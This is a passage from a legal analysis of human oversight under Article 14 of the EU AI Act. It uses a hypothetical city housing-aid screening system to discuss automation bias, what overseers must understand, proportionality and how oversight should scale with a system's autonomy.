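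Removing gender and nationality also lowered the models' accuracy from about 91% to 84.5%, so a reviewer judged only by correct predictions would have had a reason to prefer the discriminatory model. Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that professionals overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. Their statistics only partly support this, because those preferences influenced choices equally with and without AI.

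*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed biased advice much more closely. The study had 528 people in the United States screen applicants for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two of the four qualified candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that their work histories were of similar quality. Some of the simulated AI recommendations were neutral, some copied the degree of racial bias the researchers had measured in real language models, and some favoured one group completely.

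Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice had a realistic degree of bias, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. When the AI recommended only one group for high-status jobs, participants favoured that group about 90% of the time. Kyra Wilson, the study's lead author, says in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that people accepted the bias unless it was obvious. Participants resisted even obvious bias only mildly, departing from the AI's preference by 9 to 15 percentage points.

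Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before the task, rather than after it, chose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes up to 13% more often. The individual comparisons behind this figure were not statistically significant, so the result justifies further research, but the city should not rely on such a test as a safeguard. The qualified candidates were also equally good, so participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. The experiment therefore measures bias cleanly but is a poor guide to cases where a biased recommendation is visibly worse.

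*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies an oversight framework to software that scores recorded job interviews. It describes the risk as judging an applicant's fit to be lower than their actual suitability. Even an attentive recruiter may be unable to see this harm in a single file, because a recruiter who already knew the applicant's actual suitability would not need the score.

Oversight worked better at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies that its recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software offered a list of 100 candidates, which the recruiter could check or skip before searching the database of CVs. They divided a woman's chance of selection by a man's, among all the CVs available at the time, so 1 means parity.

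| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone, top of its list | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the software's list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list and searched for themselves | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who checked the list and then searched, all candidates | 0.85 |
| The same recruiters, candidates from their own searches only | 0.88 |

Several features of the work may explain the better result. The recruiters could look for other candidates instead of having to accept or reject a single recommendation. The search results hid names, photographs and gender. The selection also became fairer at each stage as recruiters looked more closely, from the CVs they saw in passing to those they opened to the people they contacted.

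The study was not randomised. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to check the list, often based on how difficult the job seemed, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. The measure also does not account for qualifications, and the result still favoured men in 85% of job categories. But the improvement from 0.70 to 0.79 is the difference between the software's selection and the selection after recruiters reviewed it, which is close to the comparison in Article 14(2).

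The housing reviewers' task is closer to choosing from the list than to searching. They cannot look for a different applicant, but they can gather other evidence, for example by phoning the family. If the company's screen had no place for such evidence, they would have only the software's assessment and their own impressions, much like the participants who had four minutes for five résumés.

### If overseers do not reduce the harm

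Suppose a trial of the housing software found as many wrongful refusals with human reviewers as without them. An inspector could conclude that the system fails Article 14, that the article requires less than a reduction in harm, or that other safeguards have to provide most of the protection.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the different roles people play in running AI systems, supports a finding of failure. It defines a human overseer as someone systematically prepared for the task and in a position to monitor and intervene "in order to substantially reduce AI-induced risks". A reviewer whose interventions predictably add as many errors as they remove is hardly in that position, whatever her job title. According to the paper, there is no ground truth for "safe enough", so it cannot set a pass mark.

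Applied strictly, this conclusion would affect the best systems most, since people find it hardest to improve on software that outperforms them. The experiments suggest a less drastic response, because each tested one arrangement of people, software and working conditions. The Jobindex recruiters' results, for example, changed with how they used the same list. A bad trial is therefore evidence against the arrangement that the company and the city tried, and the company should be able to respond by changing that arrangement and testing again.

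*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties under the Act, supports a lighter duty. It states that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. This capability reading is weak because the participants in the hiring and lending experiments would have satisfied it. They were free to ignore the software, and the European professionals often did, but discrimination persisted. If the ability to override is enough, "effectively" adds almost nothing to the requirement that people can oversee the system.

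Ineffective oversight may itself cause harm. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people accept AI more readily when a human takes part, even in a symbolic role. A family whose application is refused may be less inclined to appeal if it believes a caseworker checked the decision.

The EDPS considers that including a human is unlikely, by itself, to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. In-Mind calls the Act's approach "empirically naïve" and recommends treating oversight as one layer of a wider risk-management system, since overseers cannot stop every remaining risk. Gaudeul and colleagues similarly want an integrated system in which organisations monitor outcomes and review overseers' overrides for bias. Their experiment supports this, because removing gender from the software's inputs did more to reduce gender bias than professionals' scrutiny of the generic model. Ben Green goes further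 and would make institutions, rather than individual reviewers, justify the use of such systems. A later section discusses his proposal.

This position fits Article 14(2)'s emphasis on residual risk. But the errors left after good design are likely to be the ones with the fewest warning signs, like the hidden errors in the programming tasks. Other safeguards can therefore reduce the harm left for reviewers to prevent while making the remaining errors harder to find. They also cannot replace oversight altogether, however good they are.

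The most defensible reading applies these positions in order. If a trial shows that reviewers do not reduce wrongful refusals, the company must first change the oversight measures. If no feasible change helps, it must reduce the errors themselves under Article 9, for instance by making the software refer any file with conflicting income records to a caseworker without a recommendation. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company cannot lawfully sell the system for this purpose.

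### Requiring oversight only where tests show that it helps

While the Act was under negotiation, Johannes Walter, an economist at the German research institute ZEW, argued that it should use humans to monitor AI only when this is effective. His brief, *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023), recommended that legislators revise Article 14 to acknowledge that people often have difficulty assessing algorithmic recommendations. It also called for empirical tests, for every high-risk application, of whether human oversight is suitable for preventing harm, and for feedback on past decisions so that overseers could learn.

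The article in The Parliament Magazine proposes adding randomised controlled trials to the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. Under this proposal, nobody should use a system in its current form if it shows biases that human oversight cannot prevent. A provider might instead take "only when effective" to mean that it can drop ineffective overseers. In the housing office, that reading would let the software run without the six reviewers, whereas the proposal would stop its use.

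The final Act adopted neither rule. Article 14 applies to every high-risk system and does not require a trial. An inspector could still ask for test results as evidence that people can effectively oversee a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* treats such tests as an alternative to checklists.

The argument for testing is strong because experience with one kind of task is a poor guide to another. This also limits what a single trial can prove. If detection rates can vary from 8% to 75% between short programming tasks, the results of a trial with one city's caseworkers may not hold for another city, or for the same city after the rules on housing aid change. A provider would have to repeat the trial for different users and after major updates, which a small company might not be able to afford.

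Removing reviewers who failed the test would also make the city's decisions solely automated, so under the GDPR the city would need a national law that authorised them. In-Mind points out that human involvement can make a decision easier to explain and contest. Applicants would lose this benefit as well as the error check, and a trial that counted only wrong outputs would not measure it.

For now, a buyer can get some of the benefit of Walter's proposal without new legislation. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* observes that, until the high-risk rules apply in late 2027, contracts, if anything, will determine whether the human fallback is real. The city could make its purchase conditional on a trial in which its own reviewers assess past applications whose correct outcomes it knows. The contract could then require the company to change the system if more wrongful refusals remained after review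 than the software produced alone.

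## Establishing what the overseer must understand

The city's reviewers may be missing wrong refusals because they do not understand the software well enough. Article 14(4) requires the provider to enable overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, in point (a), and "to correctly interpret" its output, in point (c). Both phrases allow a demanding reading and a functional one. On the demanding reading, a reviewer must be able to explain why the software recommended refusing a particular family. On the functional reading, she must know where the software tends to go wrong and recognise when it does. A nurse who knows that an oral thermometer reads low after a cold drink understands it in the functional sense, even if she does not know how the sensor works.

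### What the words of points (a) and (c) require

Point (a) supports the functional reading. It concerns knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, and links that knowledge to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". A limitation is therefore "relevant" if knowing about it helps an overseer notice that something is wrong. By that test, the software's weakness with irregular incomes is relevant and the size of its model is not. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have had overseers "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final text replaced "fully" with "properly" and added "relevant", which is hard to reconcile with the demanding reading.

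The word "properly" still sets a minimum. A reviewer who has read only that the software "may make mistakes" has learned nothing that helps her decide which files to examine closely. Suppose the company's tests show that 600 of the 6,000 monthly applications come from people with irregular incomes, and that 180 of the 300 wrong recommendations are among them. The error rate is then 30% in those files and about 2% in the rest. Reviewers who know this can take 20 minutes over each of the 600 files and still have almost 6 minutes for each of the others, without needing an explanation of any single recommendation. But knowing the software's main weakness does not help them find the remaining 120 errors, which are scattered among 5,400 files.

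Point (c) is more evenly balanced. Suppose the screen shows "refuse, 0.82". If the company trained the model on caseworkers' past decisions, the figure may mean that they refused 82% of similar applications. That is not the same as an 82% chance that this family does not qualify, because the caseworkers made mistakes. A reviewer who confuses the two has misinterpreted the output, even if she can list all the factors behind it.

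Supporters of the demanding reading can reply that interpreting a recommendation includes knowing the grounds for it. Point (c) also mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available", and many such tools show which factors influenced an output. But "available" suggests that the provider may rely on existing tools, and "for example" makes the tools only one possible aid.

The qualification "as appropriate and proportionate" allows the depth of understanding to vary with the overseer's role. The Spanish supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in its non-binding guide to Article 14 that officials who grant aid and technicians who monitor the system receive the same information, but in more technical form for the technicians. The qualification should not let a company provide less information because its model is hard to explain. Otherwise the most opaque systems, which are the hardest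 to oversee, would come with the least information.

### What Articles 13, 4 and 86 add

Article 13 sets out what the provider must tell the deployer. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, which known or foreseeable circumstances may affect its accuracy, and which may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the functional reading, this is the information an overseer needs. The instructions must describe the system's technical ability to explain its output only "where applicable".

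A company will take "where applicable" to mean "if the system can provide explanations". An inspector could take it to mean "if the use calls for explanations", which would include decisions on housing aid. The company's reading is more natural, because the provision requires the provider to describe the system's characteristics, not to add any. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), an issue paper from a Brussels think tank, treats the practical meaning of Article 13 as an open question on which providers and deployers still need guidance.

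Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, which reproduces the reasons for Article 13, gives the best support for the demanding reading. According to the recital, deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works" as well as its strengths and limitations. This is more than knowing where the system fails, but less than being able to explain one output. The city could meet this expectation through a technical specialist, without training all six reviewers to the same level.

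The 2026 amendment removed any minimum level of understanding from Article 4, on AI literacy. The old version obliged providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Union explains in a recital that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular. A draft from the Council of the EU (2026) would have required only the Member States and the Commission to encourage literacy. The final version, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), keeps a weaker duty on providers and deployers.

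The amendment matters here because Recital 20 of the Act, also on the Future of Life Institute site, includes suitable ways of interpreting a system's output in AI literacy. For high-risk systems, Article 14(4) sets a specific rule that the amendment did not change. A company therefore cannot rely on the argument that it need not ensure a reviewer of such a system can interpret a score because nobody has to guarantee a level of literacy.

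The explanation that an affected person can request must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the main elements of the decision, under the European Commission's *Article 86*. Whether a reviewer needs to explain the basis for the software's recommendation depends on how she reached her decision. If she applied the city's rules to the documents herself, she can give the family her own reasons. If she simply followed the recommendation, it is the main element of the decision, and she cannot explain the decision without knowing what the recommendation was based on.

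BEUC, the European consumer organisation, reads the right to explanation strictly, insisting in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. A family would struggle to challenge a refusal if the only reason given was a score.

Article 86 cannot settle what Article 14 means, however. It covers most Annex III systems but not AI in regulated products, whereas Article 14(4)(c) applies to both. Article 86 was also added later. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points out that the Commission's proposal already required overseers to be able to interpret the output correctly but contained no right to an explanation. The piece also questions how much the new right adds if the GDPR already contains one, since Article 86(3) limits the new right to cases where other EU law does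 not provide it.

### What opaque models do to each reading

Busuioc et al. (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, trace the opacity of AI to the technical complexity of models such as neural networks and to the secrecy around proprietary systems. The software company can end the secrecy by disclosing more. Complexity is harder to deal with because even the company's engineers may be unable to say why a large neural network recommended refusing one family.

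Taken strictly, the demanding reading would bar such models from high-risk uses, but the Act contains no such ban. AESIA starts close to this position, stating that a system's design must allow people to interpret its "reasoning mechanisms and results". Its practical advice on point (c) is milder. It recommends that the provider present information from the general to the particular, adapt the language to the reader, and use counterfactuals, which state what would have had to be different for the output to change.

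A counterfactual for the housing software might read: "The recommendation would have been to grant aid if monthly income had been below €1,500." The company can find this threshold by changing the income and running the model again, even if nobody can follow the model's calculations. If the payslip shows €1,100, the reviewer can see at once that the software used a wrong figure. Counterfactuals also have limits, because several can be true of the same refusal and the company decides which ones the reviewer sees.

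Opacity also weakens the functional reading, though less obviously. Engineers can check written rules for gaps, but they learn where a neural network fails mainly by testing it. If the test files included no applicants with foreign income, the company cannot warn reviewers that the software handles them badly. An update can also change which cases the software gets wrong, so reviewers trained on last year's version may look for errors in the wrong files.

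| What the reviewers would have to know | Functional reading | Demanding reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weak spots | Which kinds of file have high error rates | The same |
| The score | What 0.82 measures | Also what raised it to 0.82 in this file |
| The data | Which income and household details the software used | Also how much each of them counted |
| Reasons for a refusal | How the city's rules apply to the family | Also why the software recommended refusal |

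Under the demanding reading of the law, reviewers need time as well as technology. If reading and checking an explanation took three minutes per file, they would spend 300 of their 720 monthly hours on it and have 4.2 minutes per file left for everything else.

AESIA's example is a system for granting aid. The officials responsible should learn in plain language whether they are complying with the aid policy, how accurate the predictions are, how consistently the system treats similar families, and the details of each prediction and decision. The system should also be able to give a family the reasons for refusing its application and the conditions under which it would accept it. AESIA therefore expects functional knowledge of the whole system and reasons in each case, although a counterfactual might supply many of those reasons.

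The functional reading fits Article 14 better, provided it includes the facts the software used in each file. Without those facts, a reviewer could not spot the misread income in the earlier example. Showing the recorded income next to the payslip would solve that problem without explaining the model's reasoning. If reviewers could find some remaining errors only by knowing the grounds for a recommendation, effective oversight under Article 14(1) would require showing them those grounds too.

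### Automation bias as a legal term

A reviewer may understand the software well and still approve its recommendations out of habit. The Act calls this automation bias, a term that covers both "automatically relying" on an output and "over-relying" on it. Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) give the fullest legal analysis of the provision in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. To their knowledge, Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias, meaning a systematic departure from rational judgement.

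Psychologists have long studied automation bias, which is well documented in aviation, and understand it mainly as a problem of misplaced attention. The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier call the Act's short definition legally expedient but scientifically simplified. EU law often gives a technical term its own legal meaning, as the Court of Justice has done with anonymous data, so that judges can apply it without following every development in computer science. Laux and Ruschemeier think point (b) works differently, because nobody can tell whether overseers are aware of the bias, or what makes them aware, without consulting research on how people behave.

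A court could instead apply the words as they stand, without drawing on the psychology. "Automatically relying" is easy enough to apply to a reviewer who never opens the file. "Over-relying" is harder, because it assumes a right amount of reliance. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who disagreed with the software was right only 32% of the time, so deferring to it in a doubtful case was usually sensible, even though this let some wrong refusals through.

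The legislative history does not explain why the Act names only automation bias. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, the European Parliament referred to experiments and called for safety by design and appropriate training "to overcome" this bias. The final recitals no longer discuss the problem. The Act also omits the opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

This one-sidedness could influence how companies design their software. A provider that worries only about point (b) has a reason to make overseers doubt every output, for example by displaying a warning on each recommendation. Reviewers would then overturn more correct recommendations, and some families would wrongly lose aid. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as decision-making power does not shift to machines, but this choice is harder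 to defend to a family that a reviewer has wrongly refused than it is to defend in principle.

Point (b) also does not apply to systems that are exempt from the high-risk class under Article 6(3). One exemption covers tools that detect patterns in past human decisions and are not meant to replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review. A caseworker may still change a correct decision because such a tool has flagged it. Laux and Ruschemeier want providers that claim an exemption to cover the duties in point (b) in their self-assessment.

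### A duty on the provider for causes at the deployer

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly object that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, in line with product-safety law, although automation bias appears at the deployer, where people use the system. Psychologists have identified causes including tiredness, conscientiousness, training, workload, task complexity, the social environment, whether people must answer for the outcome, and how the screen presents information. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the other causes.

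Each reviewer in the housing office handles about 1,000 files a month, or 50 per working day, and the company cannot shorten her queue or let her rest.

The two scholars close part of this gap by reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14. If the legislators thought the bias important enough to name, the "competence, training and authority" and "support" that the city must provide should include enabling its reviewers to be aware of it, as far as the city controls the causes. They consider this interpretation possible and plausible. The city's freedom under Article 26(3) to organise its own resources would not justify a workload that defeats the provider's oversight measures.

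A harder problem is that many useful steps do not raise awareness. Cutting the queue from 50 files a day to 30 would probably reduce over-reliance without teaching reviewers anything about their own tendencies. Read literally, point (b) does not cover such a step, so Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the Act for limiting the remedies unnecessarily.

### How to prove a bias

Article 14(4)(b) concerns awareness, which is a state of mind, and a breach can lead to a substantial fine. Courts regularly infer states of mind, for instance when they decide whether a defendant acted with intent. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that over-reliance could serve as evidence that the provider or deployer failed to make overseers aware of it. But it is limited evidence, since people can know about a bias and still give in to it. In the hiring and lending experiment described earlier, a warning about discrimination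 did not stop participants from following the discriminatory model.

Over-reliance is itself difficult to prove. One wrongly approved refusal proves almost nothing, because the reviewer may have misunderstood the rules or missed a document. Suppose the reviewers approve 120 of the 300 wrong recommendations. If a comparable team decided the same files without seeing any recommendation and got only 30 wrong, the recommendations would appear to account for the other 90. Even this comparison would not show why the software influenced the reviewers, who might have had good reason to trust it. Laux and Ruschemeier expect such re-enactments to be too slow and costly for most proceedings. They also doubt that a standard psychological test could replace re-enactments, since researchers still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour.

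They consider expert testimony more practical. A psychologist could examine what the company told the reviewers about automation bias, how the screen presented the recommendation, and the times recorded in the system's logs. If a reviewer approved 200 refusals in an hour, she spent an average of 18 seconds on each, and an expert could doubt that she had read the files without running an experiment. The parties would have to supply this evidence, because the Court of Justice is reluctant to establish facts itself. In past cases involving uncertain science, the Court has paid attention to the experts' credentials and to whether they worked for public or private institutions.

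All these methods assume that somebody knows which decisions were right. Laux and Ruschemeier use a hiring example from Langer and colleagues to show how uncertain this can be. A provider states that its system is fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the provider's test. The overseer may still judge the selection fair. She does not have to follow the provider's figure, because discrimination law determines what counts as discrimination. If the system had invited one more woman, the rates would have been equal, so a single round of hiring can prove little about whether the system is fair.

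The housing office is in a better position because the city's rules say who qualifies, so an experienced caseworker can reopen a file and usually establish the right answer. In uses where the law leaves more to judgement, such as hiring, an inspector might be able to show that overseers follow the system closely, but not that they follow it too closely.

### Whether awareness is the most a product rule can demand

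A company could read point (b) as only a duty to notify, which it could meet by explaining automation bias in the manual and putting a reminder on the login screen. One sample checklist item in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* comes close to this reading, since it checks only whether the overseer "has been made aware" of the tendency to overtrust the output.

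Critics underestimate the argument that providers need only enable awareness of automation bias. Under the Act, the provider must *enable* people to *remain aware* of the bias. The legislators did not require the provider to prevent or reduce it, although Parliament had spoken of overcoming it. Manufacturers must also be able to satisfy a product rule before the sale. A software company does not know whether a buyer's reviewers will be tired, and it would be unfair to fine it for their state of mind. Researchers do not yet know enough about the causes and remedies of the bias to support a fixed standard, and a company that pushed too hard against over-reliance might cause reviewers to override correct outputs more often.

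Laux and Ruschemeier hold that the provider is responsible for whether overseers are actually aware. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and they argue that this requirement would be meaningless if nobody checked whether the measures work. This does not fully answer the argument from the manufacturer's position, because "effectively" in Article 14(1) describes oversight of the system, not each person's awareness. It does support a more modest duty to choose measures that the provider has good reason to expect will keep typical users aware. A notice that people click away once a year is unlikely to ensure that they "remain" aware.

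The dispute over point (b) also matters less than it seems, because the list in paragraph 4 serves the general duty in paragraph 1. If showing the recommendation before the documents leads reviewers to skip the documents, the company has designed a system that people cannot effectively oversee, even if every reviewer knows what automation bias is. Awareness may be all that point (b) requires of a provider, but Article 14 as a whole requires more on the matters the provider controls.

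AESIA takes a middle position. It interprets point (b) as being about making people aware that they have final responsibility for a decision, and says they need proper training in the work that the system supports. The text refers to a psychological tendency, not to responsibility, although accountability is among the factors that psychologists associate with automation bias. AESIA recommends training with an assessment of what staff have learned, and a test mode that produces deliberate errors, which a later section discusses. The provider builds the test mode and the deployer uses it, so they share work that the Act expressly assigns only to the provider.

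These measures do more than a notice in the manual, because the city would learn whether its reviewers question the software. But they do not address causes of automation bias that are absent from a test environment. A reviewer who catches the planted errors on a quiet training day may still approve a wrong refusal at the end of a 50-file shift, and AESIA's measures for point (b) include no limit on workload.

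Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI, covering all relevant biases, so that the requirement develops with the evidence. Providers, and ideally deployers, would have to keep their knowledge up to date. They consider testing each oversight arrangement the "gold standard" but expect little support for making it compulsory, and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists as an alternative. They chose standards because they thought an early amendment of the Act unlikely. The Act was amended a year later, but with no change to Article 14, so standards remain the more realistic route. The proposal's weakness is that the research may be inconclusive, for example on whether a reminder on every file keeps reviewers alert or leads them to ignore reminders.

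Even if the provider and the deployer did everything under point (b), that would not settle whether a decision counts as automated under data protection law. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, after the SCHUFA judgment, a decision can still count as automated if the output plays the decisive part, however aware the person responsible is of her own bias. In the housing office, the city would still have to show that its reviewers' own assessment made a difference.

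## Scaling oversight to risk, autonomy and context

Someone has to work out how much time the city's reviewers need to make a real difference to decisions. Suppose a proper check of one application takes 20 minutes. The six reviewers have 720 hours a month, so they can either check 2,160 of the 6,000 applications properly or spend 7.2 minutes on every one. Article 14 offers only the words "commensurate" in paragraph 3 and "as appropriate and proportionate" in paragraph 4, with no figure that would settle the choice.

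The European Parliament wanted to put proportionality into paragraph 1, so that people could oversee a system effectively "as proportionate to the risks". According to Griesel and Matschak, the negotiators moved much of this idea to paragraph 3, where it governs the choice of measures. A provider may choose a lighter measure for a smaller risk, but people must still be able to oversee the system effectively. In paragraph 1, proportionality would have qualified effective oversight itself, and a provider could have argued that weak oversight was enough for a modest risk.

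The two scholars also see limited room for light measures, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. A provider cannot justify light oversight by comparing its product with a low-risk system such as a spam filter.

### Whether a provider may leave an ability out

Griesel and Matschak treat the five abilities in Article 14(4), from understanding the system to stopping it, as minimum requirements for oversight measures, so proportionality could add to the list but not shorten it. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a commentary from a German technical association that sells advice on AI, similarly lists the five abilities as things that oversight "must ensure".

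According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the measures must enable each ability to the extent that is appropriate and proportionate, based in particular on the findings of the risk management process. A provider could go further and argue that an ability need not be enabled at all if the findings show that it would protect nobody.

Article 14(5) counts against that step. Its requirement that two people confirm a remote biometric match does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The legislators allowed proportionality to remove this safeguard, but through a written exception that leaves the decision to EU or national law rather than to the provider.

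Parliament also proposed an exception to the stop function where human interference would increase the risks or impair the system's performance by the standards of the state of the art. The final Act omits it. Griesel and Matschak regret this, because switching off a system that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery could be fatal. An inspector could infer that the legislators considered the exception and rejected it. A provider could answer that the exception was unnecessary, because the system only has to halt "in a safe state" and the words "as appropriate and proportionate" cover the remaining cases.

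A completely rigid minimum cannot be right, however. Point (d) requires that an overseer can override the output "in any particular situation", and nobody can override a switching command that takes effect in a fifth of a second. Read rigidly, it would ban safety components in the electricity supply that act this fast. The legislators can hardly have intended that, because Annex III lists such safety components as high-risk systems, which providers may sell if they meet the requirements.

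The text is best read as requiring a provider to address all five abilities, while proportionality decides their form and degree. In the housing software, the stop function could be a setting that withdraws all recommendations and sends the files to caseworkers. This would cost the company so little that it would gain almost nothing from being allowed to omit it. A provider that reduces an ability to nearly nothing, as the maker of a fast grid component must, should have to justify the reduction from its risk assessment and show what protects people instead.

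"Commensurate" can also require more than the five listed points. None of them mentions a second reviewer, but if a wrong refusal would leave a family homeless within days, a second check may be needed to match the risk.

### Whether cost may count

Proportionality has an established meaning in EU law, and the Court of Justice set out the test in its 1990 *Fedesa* judgment. First, a measure must be suitable for its aim. Second, it must be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome measure would achieve the aim equally well. Third, its disadvantages must not be excessive in relation to the aim. The burden on whoever has to comply therefore counts at the second and third steps.

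The test normally protects people and companies against public authorities. If an inspector ordered the city to check all 6,000 files for 20 minutes each, the city would need 2,000 working hours a month, or 17 reviewers instead of six. The order would be suitable, because more checking time should catch more errors. But it would probably fail the necessity test, because 1,333 of those hours would be spent on grants, while the errors that threaten people's rights are in the 2,000 recommended refusals. Checking only the refusals would take 667 hours, which the present team has.

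Under Article 14(4), the company decides what is proportionate before any authority has issued an order, so it assesses a burden it would itself have to bear. A court would then review the company's judgement about its own costs, which is a weaker safeguard than reviewing an authority's order.

EU product law uses proportionality differently. The 2008 decision that serves as a template for product rules lets authorities set a period for withdrawing or recalling a dangerous product that is "commensurate with the nature of the risk". The greater the danger, the sooner the company must act, and its budget is not part of the comparison. Article 14(3) similarly lists risk, autonomy and context, but not cost. It allows for difficulty only by requiring the provider to build measures into the system "when technically feasible", which is a matter of engineering. Article 17(2), on quality management,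 does let the provider's size affect how it implements the rules, but still requires the same level of protection. This suggests that the legislators mentioned a provider's resources when they wanted them to count.

However, Article 9(4) seeks "an appropriate balance" in implementing the requirements, and "proportionate" in Article 14(4) must mean something more than "appropriate". The two provisions are consistent if cost can decide between measures that protect people equally well but cannot justify weaker protection. On that reading, the city can choose to review only refusals because it is cheaper, but it cannot use cost to justify spending 7.2 minutes on each refusal if proper review needs 20. Cost could excuse leaving out a measure only in an extreme case, such as when a second reviewer for every file would prevent one trivial error a year.

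The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models follows the same order. According to the European Commission's report on the code, providers must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, then give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not govern Article 14, but its approach would suit the city, which should work out what oversight requires before setting the number of posts.

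### Whether autonomy calls for more oversight or a different kind

Griesel and Matschak expect oversight requirements to rise with the degree of automation. The Act does not define these degrees, so they use the scale in a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 22989, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 6. At level 2, some sub-functions run automatically while an external agent manages the system. At level 3, the system performs sustained tasks by itself while someone stands ready to step in. At level 5, it performs its whole task without external intervention, and at level 6 it can change its own goals or area of use.

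The scale shows why "more oversight" is ambiguous. If the housing software sent out refusals by itself, nobody would check for misread payslips before the letters went out. The risk would rise, but requiring a reviewer to approve each letter would undo the automation. To keep the automation, the city would need other safeguards, such as a rule that the software never refuses a family with children, a daily check of refusals, and a delay before each letter takes effect.

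Greater autonomy therefore shifts oversight away from individual outputs and towards limits set in advance, alarms and later checks. AESIA's guide likewise calls for more demanding verification and governance where people can exercise less oversight. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that if reacting to a system's behaviour is not effective enough by itself, the Act's effectiveness requirement would oblige providers to also design for oversight in advance. The paper concerns AI agents, but the argument applies to any system that acts before a person can intervene.

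Lower autonomy can reduce the oversight measures required, but the duty of oversight still applies. The city should not judge autonomy only by how the software is described. If reviewers approve every recommendation within seconds, the software is in practice making the decisions, even if its formal role is only to recommend.

A system's level of automation may also rise or fall as it develops during use, Griesel and Matschak point out, so providers and deployers should keep reassessing whether the oversight measures fit. If an update let the housing software request missing documents from applicants and close the files of those who did not reply, the city would need a measure for closed files that its original plan lacked.

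### Two scales for matching oversight to a system

The Commission's expert group on AI distinguished three forms of human involvement, and AESIA builds its guide on them:

- **Human in command** means that people decide whether and how to use the system and bear final responsibility for it. AESIA requires this in every case.
- **Human in the loop** means that a person acts on every output before it takes effect. AESIA usually recommends this for high-risk uses, even when the volume is high.
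- **Human on the loop** means, in AESIA's version, that the system acts by itself and a person can reverse the action afterwards. AESIA does not particularly recommend it for high-risk uses, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to undo.

The expert group described the last form more broadly, including people who monitor the system while it runs. An operator watching a live screen fits that description but fits poorly into AESIA's two options, approval beforehand or reversal afterwards.

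AESIA applies the in-the-loop level to its own example of an aid-granting system. An official examines each proposal and validates it against the family's economic and social information. The agency chose this level because the decision does not have to be immediate and greatly affects the family. Both reasons also apply to the housing office. But the guide sets no time per file, and it acknowledges elsewhere that people often cannot intervene in every action because there are too many.

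*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes in-the-loop control as the strongest but slowest form of oversight, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when reviewers have too many cases to handle. The housing office runs this risk, with 7.2 minutes per file. Following AESIA's recommendation exactly would give all 6,000 families a reviewer, but that reviewer may not have had time to read their files.

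*Constitutive vs. Corrective* goes further and argues that an overseer works on the loop. She monitors the process and can intervene, but the process does not need her to produce its normal decisions. Someone who has to sign every file is instead part of the decision process. The paper concludes that well-designed oversight from outside the process may protect people better than compulsory approval from inside it. This definition of an overseer is too narrow for Article 14, because point (b) applies particularly to systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers, which implies that some overseers will be those decision-makers. But the paper's distinction helps identify a gap in the city's arrangements, where six people sign files and nobody's job is to watch whether the software as a whole has started to go wrong.

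*AI and Human Oversight* (2025) proposes "on the loop" oversight for low to medium risks, "in the loop" for medium to medium-high risks, and "in command" for the highest. It uses "in command" for the strictest level, at which the system only supports human decisions, whereas AESIA treats it as the minimum for every system. Two organisations that both promise a "human in command" may therefore mean very different things. The paper adjusts oversight to the severity, probability and detectability of the risk. These criteria are sensible, but they leave out speed, so the scale would place a life-critical grid component at the top level and require a human decision that would come too late.

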